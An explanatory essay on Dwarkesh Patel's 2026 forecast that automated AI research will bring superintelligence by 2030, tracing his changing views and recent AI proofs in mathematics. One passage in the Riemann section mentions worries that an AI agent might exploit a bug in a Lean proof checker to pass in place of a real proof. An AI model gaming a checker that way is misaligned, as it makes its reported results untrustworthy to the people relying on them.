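# Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 forecast that automated AI research will bring superintelligence by 2030

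## What Patel claims, and the steps of his argument

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. On 13 November 2026 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel published an essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, arguing that AI is already speeding up its own development and that superintelligence will follow by 2030. By superintelligence he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

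Patel hosts the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, where he conducts long interviews, many with AI researchers and economists who study AI. He and Gavin Leech wrote *The Scaling Era*, an oral history of AI from 2019 to 2025. His general manager, Max Farrens, worked with him on significant parts of the essay containing his forecast, as did Gabe Fried and Thomas Larsen. Patel had already asked guests about automated AI research in September, first three researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, then Noam Brown of OpenAI a week later. He and Brown discussed what the recent advance in mathematics implies for AI research. On 24 November he and Farrens answered critics in a recorded conversation, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. The forecast reversed the view of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in his June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think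 AGI is right around the corner*.

### Two forecasts, two dates

Patel makes two predictions, and a reader can accept one without the other.

The first concerns AI research alone. Patel thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away". Once companies have such systems, they can automate AI research, meaning they no longer need people for most of the work.

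Patel's second prediction is that, soon after that point, AI will match the best human experts in every field, "by 2030, but plausibly as early as next year", meaning 2027. He puts the two events close together because he believes automated research would produce many years of progress in one.

Patel's dates are consistent with each other. If automated researchers arrive a couple of years after November 2026, in late 2028, a year of compressed progress would end in late 2029. If they arrive in the first months of 2027, superintelligence within the same calendar year requires the compressed period to last well under twelve months. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) quotes only the early end of the first forecast, "a couple of months away", and omits the couple of years and the word "possibly".

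Other writers define superintelligence differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of that month's forecasts, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says the word usually means AI that can do approximately everything better than you can, but he also uses it for a system that can only automate AI research. He borrows two milestones with more exact definitions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Patel's first forecast is close to SAR and his second is close to TED-AI.

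### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea behind the forecast dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people could. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Salvaggio quotes the passage at the start of his critique.

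Patel starts from a much narrower system than Good, who derived the intelligence explosion from a machine that already outdoes people at everything. Patel's system is excellent at AI research but may be poor at most other work, so he has to show that it would lead to general ability. He expects a year of very fast progress, whereas in the science-fiction version that the economist Noah Smith describes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI becomes godlike almost immediately after crossing a threshold.

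### How developers make a language model

The systems in question are language models, which are very large mathematical functions that take in a stretch of text and give a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A model's output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training, these are random, so the predictions are useless.

Developers improve them in two main stages. The first is pre-training. A computer runs the model over text, compares its predictions with the token that comes next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. To predict text well, the model has to learn grammar, facts, and much of the reasoning that connects one sentence with another.

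Developers measure the result by the loss, which is the average of −ln *p* over many tokens, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. If that probability rises to one half, the loss falls to about 0.69. Since a model might do well on its training text by memorising it, developers compute the loss on text that they kept out of training, and call this the held-out loss.

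The second stage is reinforcement learning. Salvaggio describes the kind that produced much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics. The model attempts a problem, and a program checks the answer. When an attempt succeeds, the training procedure changes the parameters to make similar text more likely, and over many rounds the successful patterns become routine. The method works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a machine can check easily and reliably, such as writing a formal proof or a program that comes with tests.

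AI companies are trying to extend the same method to ordinary office work. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), a LessWrong post by invertedpassion, explains how suppliers build practice tasks to sell to them. A supplier might hire an expert in cross-border leveraged buyouts, in which an investor buys a foreign company largely with borrowed money. The expert designs a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these environments and train their models in them. The criteria are a less objective test than a proof checker, because someone had to decide what a good buyout analysis looks like.

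### What AI researchers do all day

AI researchers try to improve both stages. A researcher might suspect that changing the model's architecture or filtering the training text differently would help. They write the code, train small models with and without the change, and compare the models' scores. If the gain looks real, they test the change on larger models, because many ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one, or harm it. Researchers also spend much of the day keeping training runs going across thousands of chips, finding out why runs have gone wrong, and deciding which experiments to run with the limited computing time.

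That job includes both engineering and coming up with ideas, and people disagree about how soon AI will do each. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that all the pieces are in place to automate the engineering. He wrote that if current trends continue, we should also prepare for models creative enough to stand in for human researchers in coming up with ideas. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees about the engineering and expects models to surpass people within a few years at running large clusters of chips. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make the models dramatically different in nature. Patel's first forecast is about the best human researchers, so it covers ideas as well as engineering.

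### The argument in five steps

Patel's argument has five steps. His forecast about AI research depends on the first three, and his forecast about every field depends on all five.

1. AI already speeds up the research that produces AI. Patel cites METR, an independent evaluation organisation that studied Anthropic from the inside and credited most of a doubling in its rate of progress to the company's use of AI. He adds figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published about their own work in September. For this to be the beginning of a loop, the gain has to come from AI doing research, when a growing company is also buying chips, hiring staff and collecting data. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, separates the inputs: progress depends on computing power, data and research work, and help from AI acts directly only on the research work. The step also needs the effect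 to keep growing as the models improve, because a single speed-up that then levels off would not be a loop.

2. AI has overtaken people on well-scoped mathematics, that is, on problems with a precise statement and a definite answer. Patel runs through the years from 2023, when models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, to 2026, when an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. He places that result "about a month ago". It was in fact about two months old, since Nestor Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, dates the announcement to the week before 13 September. The mathematician Daniel Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, gives much the same history, from unreliable addition to major open questions in three years. Patel draws a rule from it, in a passage that Smith quotes: wherever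 people can check the answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice, it has gone from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years. He needs checking and practice to be the real cause of the rise. If something peculiar to mathematics did much of the work, such as its long written record of careful proofs, the precedent would carry over less well to other subjects.

3. People can measure progress in AI research in a similar way. Patel concedes a point to the philosopher Toby Ord, who found very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. He replies that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them without it. AI companies want a training recipe that works, and will take one without a theory. Persistence and a wide knowledge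 of neighbouring fields might then be enough, and he offers the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, as an invention that people could have reached two years sooner by putting together ideas already in circulation. The held-out loss is his leading example of a measure. It is a proxy measure, a number that is easy to obtain and that stands for something nobody can measure directly, in this case general ability. The step works only if such numbers go on tracking general ability after large numbers of AI researchers have begun to push on them. The checking must also stay affordable. A computer can verify a formal proof quickly, but to find out whether a training recipe is better somebody has to train a model with it.

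4. Automating AI research compresses years of progress into one. Smith quotes Patel as saying that today's AI already works at about ten times human speed and that algorithmic progress will become "radically faster". In his reply to critics Patel put a size on it: as much progress in a single year as separates OpenAI's GPT-3 from GPT-6. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so he is claiming about six years' worth. Over those six years, however, companies increased their computing power enormously as well as improving their methods. In the compressed year better methods would have to do most of the work, with whatever chips existed at the time, and the easiest discoveries would already be gone. Thinking speed alone does not settle the matter. Linch remarks that the physicists at Los Alamos would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time by thinking twice as fast.

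5. The gains are general. This is the step that turns an excellent AI researcher into an expert in every field, and Patel does not pretend that current models are halfway there. He says they are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6, which can solve Millennium Prize problems, cannot do the job of his video editor. His case rests on what happened to earlier inventions. Researchers designed the transformer to translate better, and it turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images as well. They developed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on school mathematics and simple coding, and the models then proved useful in many other areas. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, regards this as the link on which people with longer forecasts most often disagree. They expect shortages outside AI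 research to hold things up, above all the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, and he points out that METR's findings about Anthropic have no bearing on the question. Patel therefore needs a discovery that AI makes by lowering a loss or raising a test score to improve its work at jobs like video editing too, where no program can say whether the result is any good.

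## How Patel's forecast moved between 2025 and late 2026

In June 2025, Patel was arguing for a slower forecast and already used video editing as a test of AI. On 2 June he published *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, in answer to guests who thought AGI was two years away. In April 2025, he had interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander about AI 2027, their month-by-month scenario of AI taking over AI research. He told them in that interview, *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that he had changed his mind about an intelligence explosion three or four times while preparing for it.

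### Why he expected a long wait

By June he had spent over a hundred hours building small language model tools to rewrite transcripts, pick clips to post online and draft essays with him passage by passage. He scored the results at five out of ten, even though these are short tasks with text as both input and output, which should suit a language model.

A new employee might start out no better than a model, but takes feedback, notices what the audience likes, and is far better after six months. A model does learn within a session. Patel found that after he had rewritten its first few paragraphs, it began to make good suggestions for the next one, but it lost all of that when the session ended. Models lacked continual learning, the ability to make lasting improvements at a job by doing it, and he thought this was the main reason large companies had not reorganised around AI.

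He compared it to teaching the saxophone through written notes. One student makes a single attempt, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, but written notes are all that a user can pass from one session with an AI model to the next.

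Patel considered several ways round the problem and thought none would work soon. Developers could let sessions run much longer, but he pointed out in an interview with the Limitless Podcast that doubling the length of text a model attends to roughly quadruples the computation required. A model could summarise each session for the next, but he had watched Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, do this and then undo improvements they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for them. Developers could also use reinforcement learning to train a model on each part of a job, but his editors had become very good without anybody building them a practice environment for every subtask.

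So Patel expected models to keep scoring well on tests without replacing most workers. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had told him that even if AI progress stalled, companies could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting enough data on each job. Patel thought that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case.

Patel's evidence was mostly his own experience with podcast chores, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned it in a comment under the essay. Greenblatt thought fairly simple extra training would probably fix the models' problems with those tasks. He argued that something else was holding the models back in most other work. In software engineering, for example, they could not yet match a person given three hours, usually because they got confused.

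### The bets of 2025

The essay ended with two predictions on which Patel would take an even bet. By 2028, AI would do the taxes for his small business as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including chasing receipts and emailing people for missing invoices. By 2032, AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understood his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

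He meant these as midpoints of a very wide range. In the same essay he called a misaligned superintelligence in 2028 "a totally plausible outcome". He also thought the odds would worsen after 2030. Companies had been increasing the computing power used to train their best models more than fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years, and he did not think chips, electricity or the world's income could support that beyond the decade. Progress would then depend on better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy ones.

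In July, Limitless asked Patel about the 60% chance of AGI by 2040 that he had given in *The Scaling Era*. He explained it partly by what models still lacked and partly by a feeling that things take longer than people expect. He suggested a working definition of AGI as AI that can do all, or perhaps 90%, of what people do at a desk. That is close to the event in his 2032 bet, and the two numbers fit his view that the odds drop after 2030. If the chance is 50% by 2032 and 60% by 2040, the eight years in between add only ten points. If AGI had not arrived by 2032, the chance of it arriving by 2040 would be about one in five.

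The argument that later persuaded Patel had already appeared in the comments on his June essay. A reader who had worked on AI 2027 wrote that once AI automated AI research, progress would be so fast that flexible on-the-job learning, which feels like a 2032 invention, would arrive later that same year. Greenblatt likewise expected fully automated AI research to arrive before AI could match the best people at learning on the job. Patel had instead assumed that continual learning would come first, followed by an intelligence explosion as copies of one model learned every job in the economy and pooled what they learned.

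### Still a sceptic in early August 2026

He held to this view through the winter. The AI news site Transformer reported in *Teaching AI to learn* that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him about continual learning on Patel's podcast. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described himself as moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term. He was puzzled that people who expected AGI soon were also enthusiastic about AI companies buying practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argued that this training was pointless if models were about to learn on the job, and that AGI was not imminent if they weren't.

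Patel now relies on a third possibility. Companies could use the same laborious training to teach a model to do AI research, and that model could then discover how to make AI learn on the job.

In an interview released on 28 May and written up in TRIGGERnometry's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2026), Patel said that people in Silicon Valley saw him as a sceptic. They expected the singularity almost at once, while he thought it would take "5-10 years", or until 2031 to 2036. TRIGGERnometry described the singularity as AI that can do anything humans can. Patel also said that models were not amazing at discovery and did not ask good questions, though he admitted that progress had been fast.

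On 30 June 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast released *AI and the future of math*, a conversation with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson. The episode notes described mathematics as a concrete picture of what AI progress in other fields would look like. Patel had this part of his November case more than four months before he published it, but it did not change his dates by itself. On 7 August, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he was still using the example of the saxophone students to argue that AI could not do whole jobs as well as people while it depended on notes from one session to the next.

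### From August to November

Patel wrote on 13 November that he had changed his views "a ton" over the last three months, through debates on and off the podcast and watching AI on verifiable tasks. He had released his debate with Greenblatt, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, almost exactly three months earlier, on 11 August.

He said there that he had historically been sceptical of recursive self-improvement, and had expected shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to slow it down. Greenblatt argued that AI research suits AI unusually well because a researcher can see partial progress. For example, somebody trying to reach a given training loss in half the time can tell when they are halfway there. Patel agreed that mathematics was "a huge intuition pump" for him. He also imagined training a future model to do continual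 learning research, by giving it the task of building a second model that gets better each time it plays the same video game.

Patel still had two doubts. AI had found proofs and counterexamples but had not developed anything like group theory, and he suspected that AI research also sometimes needs new ways of thinking, such as scaling laws, the rules that predict how a model improves as its size, data and computing power grow. Greenblatt answered that machine learning is a shallow subject compared with mathematics, and that anyone can explain scaling laws quickly. Patel also asked why, if intelligence speeds up research so much, all the clever people trying to make models reason in 2022 had taken so long. Greenblatt attributed much of the delay to bugs, fiddly details and scarce computing power, and thought a great deal of skilled labour would have shortened it. Afterwards Patel wrote that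 Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that such a speed-up was plausible, but he did not say that he expected it.

Two weeks later Patel's language had shifted a little. In his notes to *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), an interview with Dylan Patel (no relation) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, he wrote that AI companies were moving computing power from serving customers to training "as RSI [recursive self-improvement] draws near". Later in the notes he listed RSI among the things that would come "eventually", so this was hardly a dated forecast.

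On 11 September Patel asked John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten what the most likely technical reason would be if there were not billions of superintelligences by 2036. A year earlier he had been giving such reasons himself. Millidge suggested that models might excel at whatever people put into a benchmark but never generalise beyond it, though he thought this unlikely. Schulman expected each new model to look like AGI for about a month, until its weaknesses held up the work again. He said a model can write far more code than a person without making its user a hundred times more productive. The year 2036 was the far end of the range Patel had given in May, though his question sounds like that of someone who has changed his mind.

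The next week he interviewed Noam Brown about the Navier–Stokes result, for which OpenAI had used 10,000 AI agents and 130 billion tokens. In *Agent swarms, alignment, & recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calculated that one person thinking through that many tokens during working hours would need about 4,000 years. He was shocked that anyone could fit so much thought into 88 hours, and surprised that so many agents working together did not waste more of it. Brown replied that a group is less efficient than a single agent, and that nobody has good science on groups of this size.

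In the November essay, Patel called superintelligence by 2030 a claim that he "didn't believe even a couple of months ago", so he reached his present view between about mid-September and the essay's publication. METR's report on Anthropic came out on 5 November, near the end of that period, and Mowshowitz discusses Patel among the people who reconsidered their forecasts after it. The report may have finally convinced him, but by his own account he began changing his mind in August.

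### Which forecasts can be compared

| Date | Event predicted | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish | 2028 | 50% |
| June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 | 50% |
| July 2025, from his book | AGI, roughly the automation of desk work | by 2040 | 60% |
| May 2026 | AI that can do anything people can | in 5–10 years (2031–2036) | none given |
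| "Earlier this year", as he recalled in November 2026 | Superintelligence | at least "the better part of a decade" away | none given |
| November 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | in a couple of years, possibly a couple of months | none given |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence | by 2030, plausibly 2027 | none given |

Only two rows mention superintelligence by name, and the earlier one is Patel's memory of what he would have said. The May interview supports that memory. AI that matches the best experts in every field must at least be able to do what people can do, so in May he would not have expected such AI before 2031.

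The 2032 bet allows a more exact comparison. An AI that matches the best video editors has to learn a channel's style as they do, so the new forecast includes the old event and more. The date has moved by only two years, from 2032 to 2030. It is harder to tell how much more confident Patel has become, because he gives no probability in the essay. "I now expect" suggests better than even odds, but it could mean 55% or 90%. Without a number, nobody can score the forecast as they could score the 2025 bets.

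The tax bet and the forecast about AI researchers have no counterparts in the table. Patel could be right or wrong about either one without settling when superintelligence will arrive.

### What he gave up and what he kept

The biggest change in Patel's forecast is the order of events. He used to think that AI had to learn on the job before progress could become explosive. He now expects automated AI research to come first and deliver general ability within about a year. He also interprets the field's history differently. In 2025 he cited the gap between GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, two years by his count, as a sign that even simple ideas take a long time to get working. In November 2026 he treated the transformer's two-year delay as time that AI could have saved. We can't tell from the delays alone which interpretation is right.

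Patel's opinion of current models has hardly changed. In his reply to critics, he said he had spent a year and a half arguing that these models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and that people who think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work are "totally wrong". He pointed out that IT is about 1% of the economy, and that well-scoped coding is a small part of IT.

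The advertisements on his podcast fit this. In August he told listeners that an AI agent called Grok Bot was helping him search for a new human editor. In September he said it was suggesting edits and choosing clips, one of the jobs he had scored at five out of ten in 2025. He said it used a file of his preferences, which is much like the notes that each saxophone student leaves for the next.

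## The mathematics case: from four-digit sums to open problems in three years

Patel says AI's progress in mathematics did much to change his mind about AI research. He describes this progress in five steps, from failed sums in 2023 to a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and links to a source only for the last step.

### Checking the sequence

The claim that models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers rests on Patel's word and Daniel Litt's similar recollection. Patel's claim that a model in 2024 could "barely solve any problems in a high school math competition" needs correcting. It may be fair to the chatbots of the day, but the best mathematical system was much stronger. Google DeepMind achieved a silver-medal performance at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, according to the timeline on the website of Lean, a programming language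 for writing computer-checkable proofs. The gold medal that Patel gives for 2025 was a small improvement on that result.

Patel's example for early 2026 is AI solving open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He cautions that perhaps nobody had tried these particular problems, and that a similar solution was already in print. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord likewise describes the results of those months as proofs of minor conjectures.

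Patel then skips to the Navier–Stokes equations, omitting the results in between. In May OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 1 August it announced ten more results in mathematics and computer science. With these results included, progress is still rapid but less abrupt.

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September. Patel dates it a month too late and may have been thinking of 6 October, when the company released a large batch of results. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says there were 706 and that mathematicians remember the event as "The Drop".

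### Navier–Stokes: what the agents did and what people did

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂**u**/∂t + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇p + ν∇²**u** + **f**, with ∇·**u** = 0

Here **u** is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and **f** is any outside force. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official statement of the prize problem, which has four versions. Versions A and B require a proof that the flow always stays smooth, and versions C and D require an example in which it breaks down under a smooth force.

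OpenAI's system found such an example. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets up a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it shrinks. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, while its energy stays finite. Keeping the force smooth is the hard part. If you write down a flow that speeds up without limit and use the equation to work out which **f** would produce it, that force will usually blow up too. In OpenAI's solution, the other terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

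OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its staff steered the work. On 1 September they heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they launched agents running an unreleased model on all the open ones. Some groups of agents looked for a proof and others for a counterexample. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about a fluid with no viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution to build on. They also replaced the model with a better-trained version partway through, and used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and share them with the rest. The agents found the proof itself, exchanging 2.7 million messages. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours writing it in Lean and checking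 it.

The 88 hours that Patel cites don't include years of earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation and his work with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. They combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a fluid without viscosity, but the force they needed was not smooth, and finding a smooth one was the remaining step. Fefferman called the two men the heroes of the story.

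The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they had access to the published part of this work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, appeared to suggest that OpenAI had also benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw it, but the company cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Even on OpenAI's account, the agents completed the last part of an approach that two people had spent about five years developing.

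### The Riemann hypothesis: a proof that nobody can read

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the prime numbers in 1859. Primes thin out irregularly as numbers get larger, but mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many lie below *x*. The hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate grows only a little faster than √*x*. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex values of s. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every s at which the function equals zero has a real part of ½.

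Claude, Anthropic's model, had already failed to prove this in August, but improved a related result about primes instead. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude.

Alpöge contributed more to the mathematics than OpenAI's staff had. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he first led the search through a simpler setting, then moved it to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* remarks that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI. That makes it weaker evidence for Patel's first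 forecast, in which AI does most of the work of research without needing people.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians therefore had to establish that the proof was correct without following it.

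They managed this in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

1. The statement is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared them.
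4. Every step is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted the whole proof, including two that come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one of the independent checkers took less than 28 minutes to check the proof. Joachim Breitner, who wrote another, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that Lean's users want so many checkers because AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug in a checker instead of producing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being told to try.

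### Two more results within two weeks

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent of a matrix. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger matrices, too, changing every minus sign in the determinant to a plus gives the permanent. A computer can calculate the determinant of an *n*×*n* matrix using a number of additions and multiplications that is polynomial in *n*. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no polynomial number of these operations is enough for the permanent.

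According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix takes at least 2 to the power of *c*(log *n*)^(4/3) operations, for some constant *c*. The polynomial *n*ᵏ equals 2 to the power of *k* log *n*, and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log *n*, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Aaronson (2026) points out in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both bounds are far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method takes.

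张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Claude found Anthropic's proof that VP≠VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. The article also cites Tom Gur of Cambridge, who thought the work went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. His view counts against the idea that AI succeeds only where people have nearly finished developing a method.

The invariant subspace problem was solved on 2 December. The question was whether every well-behaved linear rule for moving the points of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with ordinary lengths and angles) must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the single point zero, into itself. Anthropic published a counterexample and credited its construction to an internal Claude model. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the proof and improved its presentation.

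*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof independently and ran it through three checkers. AI proofs are not always as opaque as the one for the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean version of this one has only 3,753 lines, and within days the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a written explanation of the construction. The counterexample contradicts two preprints from 2023, one of them by Per Enflo, who had built a counterexample himself in 1987 for a more general kind of space.

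### Why mathematics came first

A machine can check a proof, which makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning. Machine checking also lets mathematicians accept a result before they understand it. Understanding a major proof usually takes them months, according to Yates (2026) in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Alessandro Maria Masullo, for example, wrote a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and they are still working through it. By September, Buckmaster had adopted machine checking as the standard for his own work. A post that month on Computational Complexity (2026) reports that he held back one result because the Lean check had not finished.

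People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had written the statement down before anyone had a proof. A newly invented concept would have no such vetted definition.

Attempts at a proof can also run side by side. Noam Brown told Patel in September that models do better the longer they think, but that nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so OpenAI runs many agents at once. Mathematics suits this because an agent needs only a computer and something to read, and a wrong idea wastes only computing time. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried that week. More than half went into problems other than Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI announced no solution to any other Millennium problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the total computing cost at several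 million dollars, which is more than the prize.

The third advantage is breadth. Two years before his essay, Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models that know so much about so many fields do not connect ideas across them. He now thinks they do so in mathematics. The neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure this in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. He sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics, then counted how often a step in one field relied on a step in another. The Riemann proof scored highest on both his measures. Its steps covered the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps crossed from one field to another.

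This is suggestive at best. Zador says that he is not a mathematician and that software did the sorting, partly from file names. He compared two AI proofs with three human ones, and a proof of 17 million lines can cover more areas than a short one. The remarks that prompted him to draw the map are better evidence. Mathematicians including Terence Tao had said that AI proofs range over more areas of mathematics than human proofs do.

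### Ord's objection and Patel's reply

Ord published his essay on 23 August, before the Navier–Stokes result, and accepted that AI might take over proof entirely. He thinks of mathematics as a stack of activities. Machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and, over the last 40 years, most of the routine manipulation of formulas. Proof is next. He values the two activities above proof more: finding the right questions and opening new fields, as mathematicians did when they invented probability theory or the geometry of curved space.

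Part of his argument about questions is that the number of possible mathematical statements grows exponentially with their length. Ord calculates that if a machine worked through them all and could prove any true one in a microsecond, the stars would burn out before it reached the unit distance problem, even though that problem is short. A good mathematician must therefore find promising questions while looking at almost none of the bad ones.

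Ord also measures the value of a question in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question adds only one bit, so the question already contains all but one bit of the information in the theorem that settles it. He concludes that finding the question can be half of the work or more. This argument is less convincing, because bits measure how long a statement is rather than how hard it is to decide. For example, mathematicians have spent 167 years looking for the one bit missing from the Riemann hypothesis.

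Ord's explanation of why AI might lack this skill is stronger, and it follows from Patel's own rule about checking and practice. Nobody has a good test of whether a mathematical question is worth asking, so developers have nothing to reward in training. Ord sees no reason to expect models to have the skill unless they pick it up by accident, from reading mathematics or learning to prove things. But he finds very little evidence either way, and says that AI may take over these activities too, perhaps very quickly.

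Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem even "without the ability to ask powerful questions or find profound new fields". That is fair as a statement about the AI, but people had already supplied what it lacked. Mathematicians had spent decades identifying the right question, Fefferman had written it out in four exact versions, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a promising approach. The result shows how much AI can do once somebody has asked a good question, which Ord had not denied.

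Patel's reply shifts the question from what is left of mathematics to what AI research requires, which is reasonable in an essay about AI research. His reply succeeds if the useful questions in AI research are already as clearly defined as a prize problem, and that depends on how well a machine can check progress in that field.

It does not support his second forecast, however, which covers every field, including mathematics. The best mathematicians ask new questions and create new subjects. For that forecast to come true, AI will have to do both by 2030. Ord found little evidence of AI doing either, and Patel has to rely on automated AI research to discover how.

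The results since his essay have not changed this much, because people posed all three problems decades ago or more. The Riemann proof does support Patel's forecast in one respect. Tao told him in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they are "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created", or else a new connection between fields. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. If that holds up, AI can get further without new theory than Tao expected, but the most famous AI proof so far is not an example of AI opening a new field.

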